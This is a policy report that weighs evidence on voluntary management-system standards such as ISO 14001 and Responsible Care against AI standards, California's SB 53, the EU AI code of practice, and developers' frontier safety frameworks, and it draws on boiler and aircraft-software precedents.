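1. They estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, mostly from data for 1995 and 1996 on its compliance record, inspections, penalties and emissions, along with its size, its neighbourhood and state policy.
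2. They compared how much time facilities spent out of compliance, adjusting for that likelihood and for each facility's earlier record.

Certification reduced the time out of compliance by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or

0.077 × 365 ≈ 28 days a year

which Potoski and Prakash give as about 25 days. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 days to about 52.

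Before adjustment, the difference was much smaller, at about four days a year. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustment, which implies that the certified facilities would otherwise have done worse than the rest. That is possible, as the example with the dangerous factories showed, but a reader has to trust the model. The unadjusted averages are also doubtful, because the study gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities too, which can't be right if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%.

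The model relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing its chance of getting certified. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that American clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting rather than emission levels. Still, a heavy polluter may have more equipment to maintain and more chances to break a rule. The researchers report that the result did not depend on this choice and that several other statistical models also linked certification to better compliance.

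Timing is another weakness, because the study counted a facility as certified if it had joined by the end of 2001, but the measurements start in January 2000. For facilities that joined late, much of the measured period came before certification, though some may have improved while preparing for their first audit.

A facility can comply better with the law without polluting less. *Covenants with weak swords* examined emissions at more than 3,000 facilities under the same law and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. This makes it less likely that certified facilities had only become better at filing permit documents.

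Paperwork was nevertheless a large part of the cost. All three managers of certified plants whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed described it as substantial, and setting up and auditing a system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. More paperwork and better practice can evidently go together. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that a management system helps sites that break rules out of ignorance, while outside audits discourage those that would break them deliberately, but their data do not cover what happened inside the plants.

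An average can also hide symbolic adoption. If half of the certified plants used the system and the other half only kept the documents, an average improvement of 25 days could mean 50 days at the plants that used it and none at the rest. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied how the quality of ISO 14001 implementation affects a facility's environmental performance. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite their study as one of many that stress the importance of how a company implements a standard, especially whether managers and employees take part.

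### A chemical industry programme without outside checks

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, about 180 firms, had to adopt the programme. It contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

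King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how little the programme could force a company to do. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each company. A firm could satisfy this by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the programme, but had never done so.

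It was reasonable to think this could work without penalties. The association brought executives together at thousands of meetings a year, where those with poor records might feel embarrassed and learn from the others. New staff might also come to see responsibility for the surrounding community as a normal part of the job. The opposing argument was that poor performers would join to look like everyone else, and outsiders who couldn't observe a plant's practices couldn't then tell a careful company from a careless one.

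Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, which favoured the opposing argument. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and accounted for plant size and product type.

That doesn't prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. Large companies may have joined because they had much to lose from another Bhopal, while small ones stayed out for other reasons, and members may have faced harder problems to begin with. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the programme greatly improved its members' performance. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

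The nuclear power industry's own association had more power over its members. King and Lenox note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored the institute therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

### What the more successful programmes had in common

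Potoski and Prakash also summarise research on two US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programmes, which can be roughly compared with the certified standards and Responsible Care.

| Programme | What members agreed to | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 | A management system with outside audits | Less time out of compliance and lower emissions |
| OHSAS 18001 in the United States | A management system with outside audits | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
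| EPA's 33/50 programme | Cuts in certain chemicals | Significantly lower releases of those chemicals |
| EPA's climate programme | A promise to reduce emissions | No greater cut in carbon dioxide than at other electric utilities |
| Responsible Care | Practices that members assessed themselves | Slower improvement than in the rest of the industry |

Outside audits are the clearest difference between the two certified standards and Responsible Care. All three mainly prescribed procedures and let companies set their own targets, so vague requirements alone don't explain why Responsible Care did worse. The success of the 33/50 programme suggests a specific target can also help, since anyone could look up whether releases of the named chemicals had fallen.

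The evidence on sanctions is less clear. According to Potoski and Prakash, ISO 14001 seemed to have no way to punish members that fell short, although it required annual audits. An outside audit may partly serve as a sanction, because a company has to fix what the auditor finds to keep its certificate. Responsible Care had a penalty on paper, but no outsider checked whether a member company deserved it.

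Pressure from regulators probably also helped. Facilities that were inspected more often were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, and the standard then helped them obey laws that inspectors already enforced. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would have worked under weaker laws. But chemical companies were also subject to American environmental law, so regulation alone was not enough to make Responsible Care succeed.

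King reaches a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He says effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. They also evaluate compliance impartially, often through third parties, and have a way to revise their rules. Responsible Care had no outside certification before 2002. According to King, a federal government report credited his research with Lenox for helping the programme improve.

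The five programmes differ in too many ways to establish which feature mattered most, and the studies measured different outcomes in different years. Outside audits are the best-supported explanation, but their effect probably depends on what the auditor can observe.

### Which of these conditions AI standards meet

ISO/IEC 42001 has outside audits, so it is closer to ISO 14001 than to Responsible Care. EN 18286 is closer to Responsible Care for now because makers of hiring software can assess themselves, but European regulators will be able to penalise them later. Customers add some pressure in both environmental management and AI. Ford required ISO 14001 certificates from its suppliers, and Microsoft now accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from AI suppliers.

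The law behind AI standards is much weaker than the environmental law behind ISO 14001. An American factory with an ISO 14001 certificate already had a permit, inspections and a public record of violations, so its management system had a clear purpose. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate often has no comparable rules to comply with. Colorado has dropped the duty it placed on companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the EU's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

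Factories also had the advantage that people largely agreed on what counted as a failure. A worker's broken arm is an injury at any company. But if hiring software rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant may never find out, and two companies may disagree about whether an error occurred. This makes it harder for a company using such software to tell whether its procedures are working.

These differences make it risky to apply the 20% reduction in injuries to AI. The older studies show that a management system standard can change more than documents, but they give little reason to expect a large effect from a standard whose users decide what to measure.

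### Data that would allow the same test for AI

To repeat the American injury study for AI, researchers would need:

- the date and scope of each certificate, including certificates that companies gave up or lost
- incidents from certified and uncertified companies, under one definition and from before and after certification
- the product and version involved in each incident
- how many people used the product, so that a popular product doesn't look dangerous merely because it is popular

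Data on certificates are easier to collect than data on outcomes, although CertSearch has gaps and some certificates describe their scope poorly. The EU's rules on reporting serious incidents could eventually provide some of the outcome data, because they will apply to high-risk systems whether or not the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Incident reports would also be biased, because a certified company is supposed to log complaints and failures and so may report more incidents than a competitor that never looks for them. Its record could get worse in the first year after certification even if its product got safer. Reports from users, courts or hospitals would depend less on the company's record-keeping.

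The number of incidents is also a problem. Suppose that certification reduces them by 20%, as OHSAS 18001 did with injuries, and that researchers compare two equally large groups with the same amount of use. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the expected numbers of incidents have to satisfy roughly

2.8 × √(1/certified + 1/uncertified) = ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22

which works out at about 280 incidents in the certified group and 350 in the other. There were perhaps 350 certified organisations in mid-2026. If 8% of them had an incident in a year, the share that Stanford HAI's survey found among organisations in general, that would be 28 organisations. Even with three incidents each, they would supply less than a third of what the certified group needs.

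Potoski and Prakash could work with 151 certified facilities because non-compliance was common and regulators recorded it every month. Researchers could get similarly frequent data on AI by testing products themselves. They could send the same 2,000 invented job applications to certified and uncertified hiring tools every quarter, beginning well before the certified companies' first audits, and count how often each tool ranked a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Companies would not have to report anything, but researchers would need access to the tools. Researchers could also make some of the pre-audit measurements later if companies kept old versions of their software, which is not possible with a factory's past emissions.

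Information security would be a useful field for trying the method on real incidents. ISO/IEC 27001 has far more certificates than ISO/IEC 42001, and breach notification laws in American states already make incidents public. Researchers could match certified companies with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and breach history, then compare how often each group had to notify its customers after the certifications. Better-run companies may discover breaches that others miss, so the study would also have to record who found each one.

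## Frontier safety rules in California and the EU

The laws described so far mostly concern ordinary uses of AI, such as scoring rental applicants. California and the EU also regulate the developers of the most capable models because of severe risks, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. California's law, SB 53, requires these developers to describe how they use standards but doesn't name any. The EU lets them rely on a code of practice because no harmonised standard exists for their models. In both places, developers largely decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

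### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning any developer of such models whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, that gives

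6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

or a little under half of California's threshold. But the law also counts later training. If the developer spent another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't cover a biased hiring tool, even if it harms many people.

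A large frontier developer has to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

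The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights, which are the parameters a thief would need to run the model.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, which was in an earlier version of the bill shown on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). This was a significant loss, because outside audits seem to have mattered a lot in older voluntary programmes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the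 bill's approach "very light-touch".

### Where standards enter the California law

The first of the ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. This is a weaker requirement than the duty to show alignment with standards that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes. A developer could probably meet it by writing "we review ISO/IEC 42001 every year and have adopted its approach to assigning responsibility", even if none of its tests had changed.

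Lawmakers added the clause in the final round of amendments. The previous version would have required developers to describe their testing procedures for catastrophic risk "in specific detail", according to its summary. The final law still covers thresholds and assessments, but developers only have to describe their approach to them.

Unlike the laws in Colorado and Texas, SB 53 gives no general defence to a company that follows a standard. Its closest equivalent to a safe harbour covers incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that meets those rules then also complies with the state's reporting rules. NIST guidance could qualify, but an ISO standard could not, because it is not a federal document.

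Standards could also affect whom the law covers. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", taking into account widely accepted national and international standards. If ISO adopted a better measure than computing operations, the department would have to consider it, but the legislature would decide whether to change the definition.

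The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" may matter more than the reference to standards. The legislature states in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. A developer can therefore address the clause by describing what it and its competitors already do.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks, as Anthropic notes in a text that MarketNews reposted. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would adopt the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, and override state laws. If such a law passed, California's loose wording on standards could apply nationally.

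### Which standards the developers name

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Meta released the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, and xAI (2026) updated its framework in June.

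| Developer | Standards and outside frameworks named | Task | Does a threshold, test or release decision rest on one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in its announcement | None stated | The announcement refers to Anthropic's own tiers |
| Google DeepMind | No ISO, IEC, IEEE or NIST document; security levels from the research organisation RAND | Protecting model weights | RAND's levels are part of release decisions, with exceptions |
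| Meta | None in its sections on governance and thresholds | None stated | No, Meta sets its own thresholds |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | "Inform" the general approach | No, OpenAI sets its own tiers |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; SOC 2 | Information security and privacy | No |
| xAI | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Yearly reviews | None specified |
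| xAI | NIST 800-171; SOC 2 | Information security | No |

Only the ISO and ISO/IEC documents in the table are consensus standards. NIST 800-171 is a government guide to protecting sensitive information, and SOC 2 is a type of audit report that accountants issue. Anthropic's full framework may cite standards that its announcement leaves out, and the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Developers that mention ISO/IEC 42001 do so briefly. OpenAI mentions it in part of one sentence, alongside METR, a research group that proposed the first policies of this kind. xAI adds that it integrates the standards it consults into its benchmarks and safeguards, but names no benchmark that came from them. An earlier version of its framework, xAI (2025), also listed practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, such as its red-teaming protocols. The matching sentence in the 2026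 version omits them. Neither company explains what it would have done differently without ISO/IEC 42001.

Standards have a definite use in security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, so developers limit access to the weights. An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 27001 can check whether former employees still have access. OpenAI lists this certification, along with simulated attacks, among the ways it tests its security controls.

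RAND's levels specify how strong an attacker the company must be able to resist, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not. Google recommends an enhanced version of RAND's level 2 for models that could substantially help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI researchers. RAND cautions that the measures it lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Google adopts RAND's goals but not those measures. Google can also release a model with weaker security if that security at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. Under this exception, if every developer's security were poor, each could cite the others to justify its own.

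### How developers decide that a model is too dangerous

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons show how little a release decision depends on standards. A model reaches tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. The company decides in roughly four steps:

1. It runs tests that stand in for the real danger, with scores fixed in advance that would suggest the model has reached the tier.
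2. It weighs further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.
3. It makes what it calls a holistic judgement on whether the model has reached the tier.
4. It adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it doesn't release the model.

ISO/IEC 42001 would not provide a passing score for step 1 or a limit for step 4. OpenAI comes closest to using an outside standard in tier 3, where it cites as an example a category of dangerous germs from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

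Meta publishes more numbers. It first gives a model a set of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model poses no more than a moderate risk of the intrusions and software exploits that the test covers. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt at that limit is

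1 − (1 − 0.75)^(1/10) ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. A model that reaches the limit has to face harder and more realistic challenges, and Meta treats it as high-risk until those are finished.

Meta also gives an example for biological weapons, in which a model must respond safely to at least 80% of the dangerous requests in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when the tester uses typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta could therefore release a model that fails to respond safely to 60% of the requests when the tester uses those tricks, though it says it may demand more of a more capable model. An outsider with access to the model and the test could check the result, but Meta chose the numbers and can change them.

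SB 53 could discourage developers from publishing such numbers. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and it is much easier to prove that a model scored 75% instead of 80% than that a holistic judgement was wrong. Meta published its figures anyway, though it calls the biological ones illustrative.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also limited their exposure by keeping two documents. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that its compliance framework is for meeting legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. California probably cannot enforce a promise as part of the compliance framework if it appears only in the voluntary document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member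 at the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to split its framework, but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement and for not making clear who can block a release.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly described all five developers' frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

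### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and any others that the Commission's AI Office designates, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the 4.8 × 10²⁵ model in the earlier example would come under EU rules before California's. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure.

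Providers that followed a harmonised standard would get the usual presumption of conformity with these duties. Until such a standard exists, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice, which carries no such presumption, or convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Commission had 13 independent experts draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. They started in September 2024 and finished on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later, compared with 41 months for EN 18286. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EN 18286, because the code didn't have to win a vote of national standards bodies and its drafting began after the Act was final.

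Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU AI Code of Practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act and show by other means that it does.

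Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, looks for systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable against criteria it sets itself, and adds safeguards. It also reports to the AI Office on each model. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which METR (2025) reads as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. This is more demanding than SB 53, which requires only a description. The requirement should also rise as methods improve, whereas a consensus standard stays the same until a committee revises it. But someone still has to decide what best practice is, and most of the people who know it best work for the developers.

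### Did the code change what developers cover?

The developers' frameworks offer a small test of the code's effect. The chapter names four systemic risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as the use of models to distort elections. Developers have written about the first three for years, so manipulation is the risk most likely to appear in a framework because of the code.

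| Developer | Signed the safety chapter? | Harmful manipulation among its stated risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, as an exploratory category |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, as an exploratory category |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Not in the announcement of its framework |
| Meta | No | No, though it covers large-scale fraud |

This pattern suggests that the code influenced what developers write down, and xAI cites the chapter as the source of its four categories. But five companies are too few to prove this, and Meta has another reason to leave manipulation out, since it excludes harms that build up gradually and could be remedied.

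There is less evidence that engineering has changed. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release suits much of this risk better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since an influence campaign depends on what many users do with a model over time. But as a result, the code has added a risk to OpenAI's list without adding a tier that could hold back a release. xAI has separate sections committing it to benchmarks for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but no such section for manipulation.

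### Enforcement and the missing standard

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large developer could be fined far more in the EU than for a single violation in California.

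No fine or formal decision against a model developer has become public since August 2026. Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a company, and the Commission may be settling problems privately by asking for documents or changes. The lack of public cases is therefore not evidence that developers comply or that the Commission has been lenient.

A harmonised standard for these models looks years away. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only the rules on high-risk systems, so a developer can't use EN 18286 to get a presumption of conformity for a general-purpose model. If the Commission requested a new standard now and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in 2030. Until then, signatories can keep using the code.

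### What came from standards bodies and what from developers

The main ideas in both sets of rules came from outside the standards bodies. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a developer first tried one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. California and the EU then made a version of that promise a legal requirement. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years.

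| Element of the rules | Main origin |
|---|---|
| A published safety framework | METR's proposal and developers' policies |
| Thresholds based on what a model can do | Developers' policies |
| Stronger safeguards once a model passes a threshold | Developers' policies |
| Controls on access to systems and data | Partly ISO/IEC and NIST security documents |
| Assigned responsibilities and regular reviews | Common to ISO/IEC 42001 and developers' policies |

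ISO/IEC 42001 may have influenced the last row, but companies assigned responsibilities and reviewed their work long before it existed, so its contribution is hard to isolate. The security standards are more likely to have had an influence. Although they were not written for AI models, they give developers established controls and auditors who know how to check them.

Developers also seem to borrow from one another. Google's framework lists policies from Anthropic and OpenAI among its sources, but no ISO document. Two consecutive sentences in xAI's framework, on how it weighs the risk that remains after safeguards, are identical to sentences OpenAI had published a month earlier. Either xAI copied them or both companies used the same unnamed source. The sentences refer to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework defines tiers in tables for most of its categories,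 but xAI's sections on risk contain no such tables. The wording has spread faster than the method behind it, which is one way symbolic adoption can occur without a standard or certificate.

Developers have not yet agreed on a method that a standards committee could codify. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared five companies' frameworks and found that they were similar in overall structure but often differed in terminology, processes and implementation.

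Some developers are now trying to shape the standards. OpenAI reports in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI wants assessors to disclose which system they tested, which tools it could use and how they tried to bring out its full abilities.

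## Whether standards bodies could carry frontier safety requirements

California and the EU largely leave developers to set their own limits on severe risks. A legislature that wanted firmer limits could set the goals itself and ask standards bodies to write the technical details. This approach worked for steam boilers and aircraft software. Frontier models are harder, mainly because nobody can yet measure their dangers as reliably as an inspector can measure a boiler plate.

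### What a legislature would delegate

People often call for frontier safety "standards" without specifying which kind they want, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observes. The proposal considered here is specific. Imagine a law that forbids developers to release a model that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon. Lawmakers can debate that goal, but engineers can't test a model against it until a standards committee supplies:

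- a threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks
- a test, including the number of novices, the tasks, and the tools that the comparison group may use
- the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, and how well they must work

The law would then require companies to follow the standard, or give those that did a presumption of conformity.

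The threshold is only partly a technical matter. Whether ten points is tolerable depends on how much risk a society will accept for the model's benefits, and microbiologists have no special authority on that. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, accepts this, and its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls for "inclusive public discourse" on acceptable trade-offs. Lawmakers could keep the decision for themselves by writing the number into the statute, but they would need to understand the test well enough to know what the number meant.

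### The case for delegation

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) makes an early argument for using standards bodies. Experts who sit on a standards committee help write the text, whereas lawmakers can ignore a researcher's testimony. The committees also have long experience settling technical disagreements, and their documents can take effect in many countries at once.

Trade law helps international standards spread, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their product rules on them where suitable ones exist. Companies can spread a standard too. A multinational that has to follow it in one large market may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, and may then lobby other governments to impose it on competitors. Cihon gives the example of DuPont, which pushed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United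 States regulated them. Accreditation bodies and auditors already exist, so a legislature would not have to build an inspection system from scratch.

These arguments are weaker for frontier safety than for most products. Like ethics standards, frontier safety standards would mainly protect people outside the company, and a developer that skips a weapons test saves money, so someone would have to enforce the standards. Cihon did not expect a standard for the safety of basic AI research to emerge without a concerted effort.

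Trade law would not fill that gap. The agreement covers products and the processes used to make them but not fundamental research, and some of the most important safety work takes place before there is a product to sell. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows methods from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing much of this work before the final training run. Scholars also disagree about whether the agreement covers purely digital goods, and it lets governments depart from international standards for urgent reasons of safety or national security.

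There is some evidence that safety standards can influence engineers' work. An employee of a company developing self-driving cars told Cihon that every team there had a safety strategy citing ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related electronics in vehicles. This evidence comes from a single conversation, but it concerns what teams write into their plans rather than what executives support.

### Steam boilers

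In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law in 1907. Other states began writing their own rules, and manufacturers risked having to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 and produced the first edition of its boiler code in 1914.

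The code told engineers how much pressure a boiler could hold:

maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × joint efficiency) / (radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam compared with solid plate. The early code used a safety factor of five, so a new boiler should withstand about five times its permitted pressure. For steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, plates half an inch thick, seams 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the limit is

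(55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (30 × 5) ≈ 147 pounds per square inch

An inspector could measure the boiler's plate, check the steelmaker's records and test the boiler with water at one and a half times the permitted pressure. No one had to judge whether the manufacturer's risk assessment was reasonable.

States and Canadian provinces made the ASME boiler code mandatory by writing it into law. ASME itself could not force anyone to use it. Insurers also had reason to support the code, because they paid when a boiler exploded. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting the boilers it insured since 1866. From 1919 a national board of state inspectors set common qualifications for inspectors, and a manufacturer needed a qualified inspector's approval to stamp a boiler as meeting the code. Many of these inspectors worked for insurers.

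The boiler code is a good precedent for making a private standard binding, but not for writing one before accidents happen. The committee could study thousands of explosions, and the physics of a steel cylinder did not change while it worked. A frontier safety law would aim to prevent the first catastrophe, so it would have to be written without a comparable record of accidents.

### Aircraft software

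Aviation is closer to AI because its regulators also had to deal with software too complex to test completely. American rules require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running on one computer.

RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote a standard on the evidence that developers of aircraft software must produce. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and grades software from A to E by the harm a failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could crash the aircraft, must meet 71 objectives, level D software 26, and level E software none.

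One objective for level A is to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome. If the software may reverse an engine's thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, engineers need three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. With ten conditions they need 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every possible combination. The requirement is demanding and changes what engineers do, and an outsider can check the results.

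DO-178C is formally voluntary. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it as one acceptable way to meet the law. A manufacturer can propose another method but has to persuade the FAA, and the standard gets most of its force from the FAA's power to keep the aircraft on the ground.

Such a standard can miss an unsafe specification, even when software is carefully tested against it, as Boeing's 737 MAX shows. The flight control software involved in two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, largely worked as Boeing had specified. But Boeing had misjudged how pilots would cope when a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

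The testing method does not transfer easily to language models either. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so a few prompts can exercise nearly every line of its code and still reveal little about how it will respond to others. EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, began work on a separate standard for machine learning in aircraft in 2019. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that British offshore operators must by law produce a safety case, a structured argument that an installation is safe, while frontier AI lacks comparable standards.

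### Drafting is slower than model releases

ISO's usual schedule looks far too slow for frontier AI. A list of new projects from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) puts several on a 36-month track, including a method for detecting ethylene oxide in spices. If developers released a leading model every four months, they would release nine in that time. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act took more than 36 months.

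*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that, to avoid becoming outdated, a standard must either change as fast as the technology or use vague phrases such as "state-of-the-art", which offer little guidance to users or auditors.

The best reply is to revise the changing parts of a standard separately from the stable ones. ASME now publishes a new edition of its code every two years and issues rulings on new materials and designs between editions. A frontier standard could put duties and definitions in the main text, and test questions and pass marks in an annex that a smaller group revises every few months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends regular reviews and rules for handling threats that the current text does not cover.

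Some standards developed quickly have succeeded. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites the internet's TCP/IP protocols, which developed through open trial and revision and overtook OSI, a more formal rival. But engineers adopted TCP/IP because they wanted their networks to connect, and a stricter weapons test offers developers no such benefit. Frequent revision, like the EU's fast-track drafting group, also favours people who can attend every meeting. Faster procedures can keep a good standard current, but experts still can't write the first version until they know what it should contain.

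### Much of the knowledge sits inside a few companies

Only a few developers train the most capable models, and they know the most about how those models fail. In 2019 Cihon complained that leading AI research organisations were missing from standards committees. That has partly changed, since OpenAI now takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee.

Governments know things that developers don't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before their release, and security agencies see attacks that outside researchers never see. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that standards committees use that intelligence.

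An international committee is a bad place to share a precise test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because the test would reveal which steps are hard. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended SC 42's meeting in April 2026, including delegates from the United States and China, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Publishing the test would help the people it was meant to stop, and developers could train their models to pass it. The standard would have to specify how to run a secret test, such as who keeps the questions and how often they change, and leave the questions to a government laboratory. That would be workable, but the standards body would no longer supply the most important content.

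### Consensus and the developers' influence

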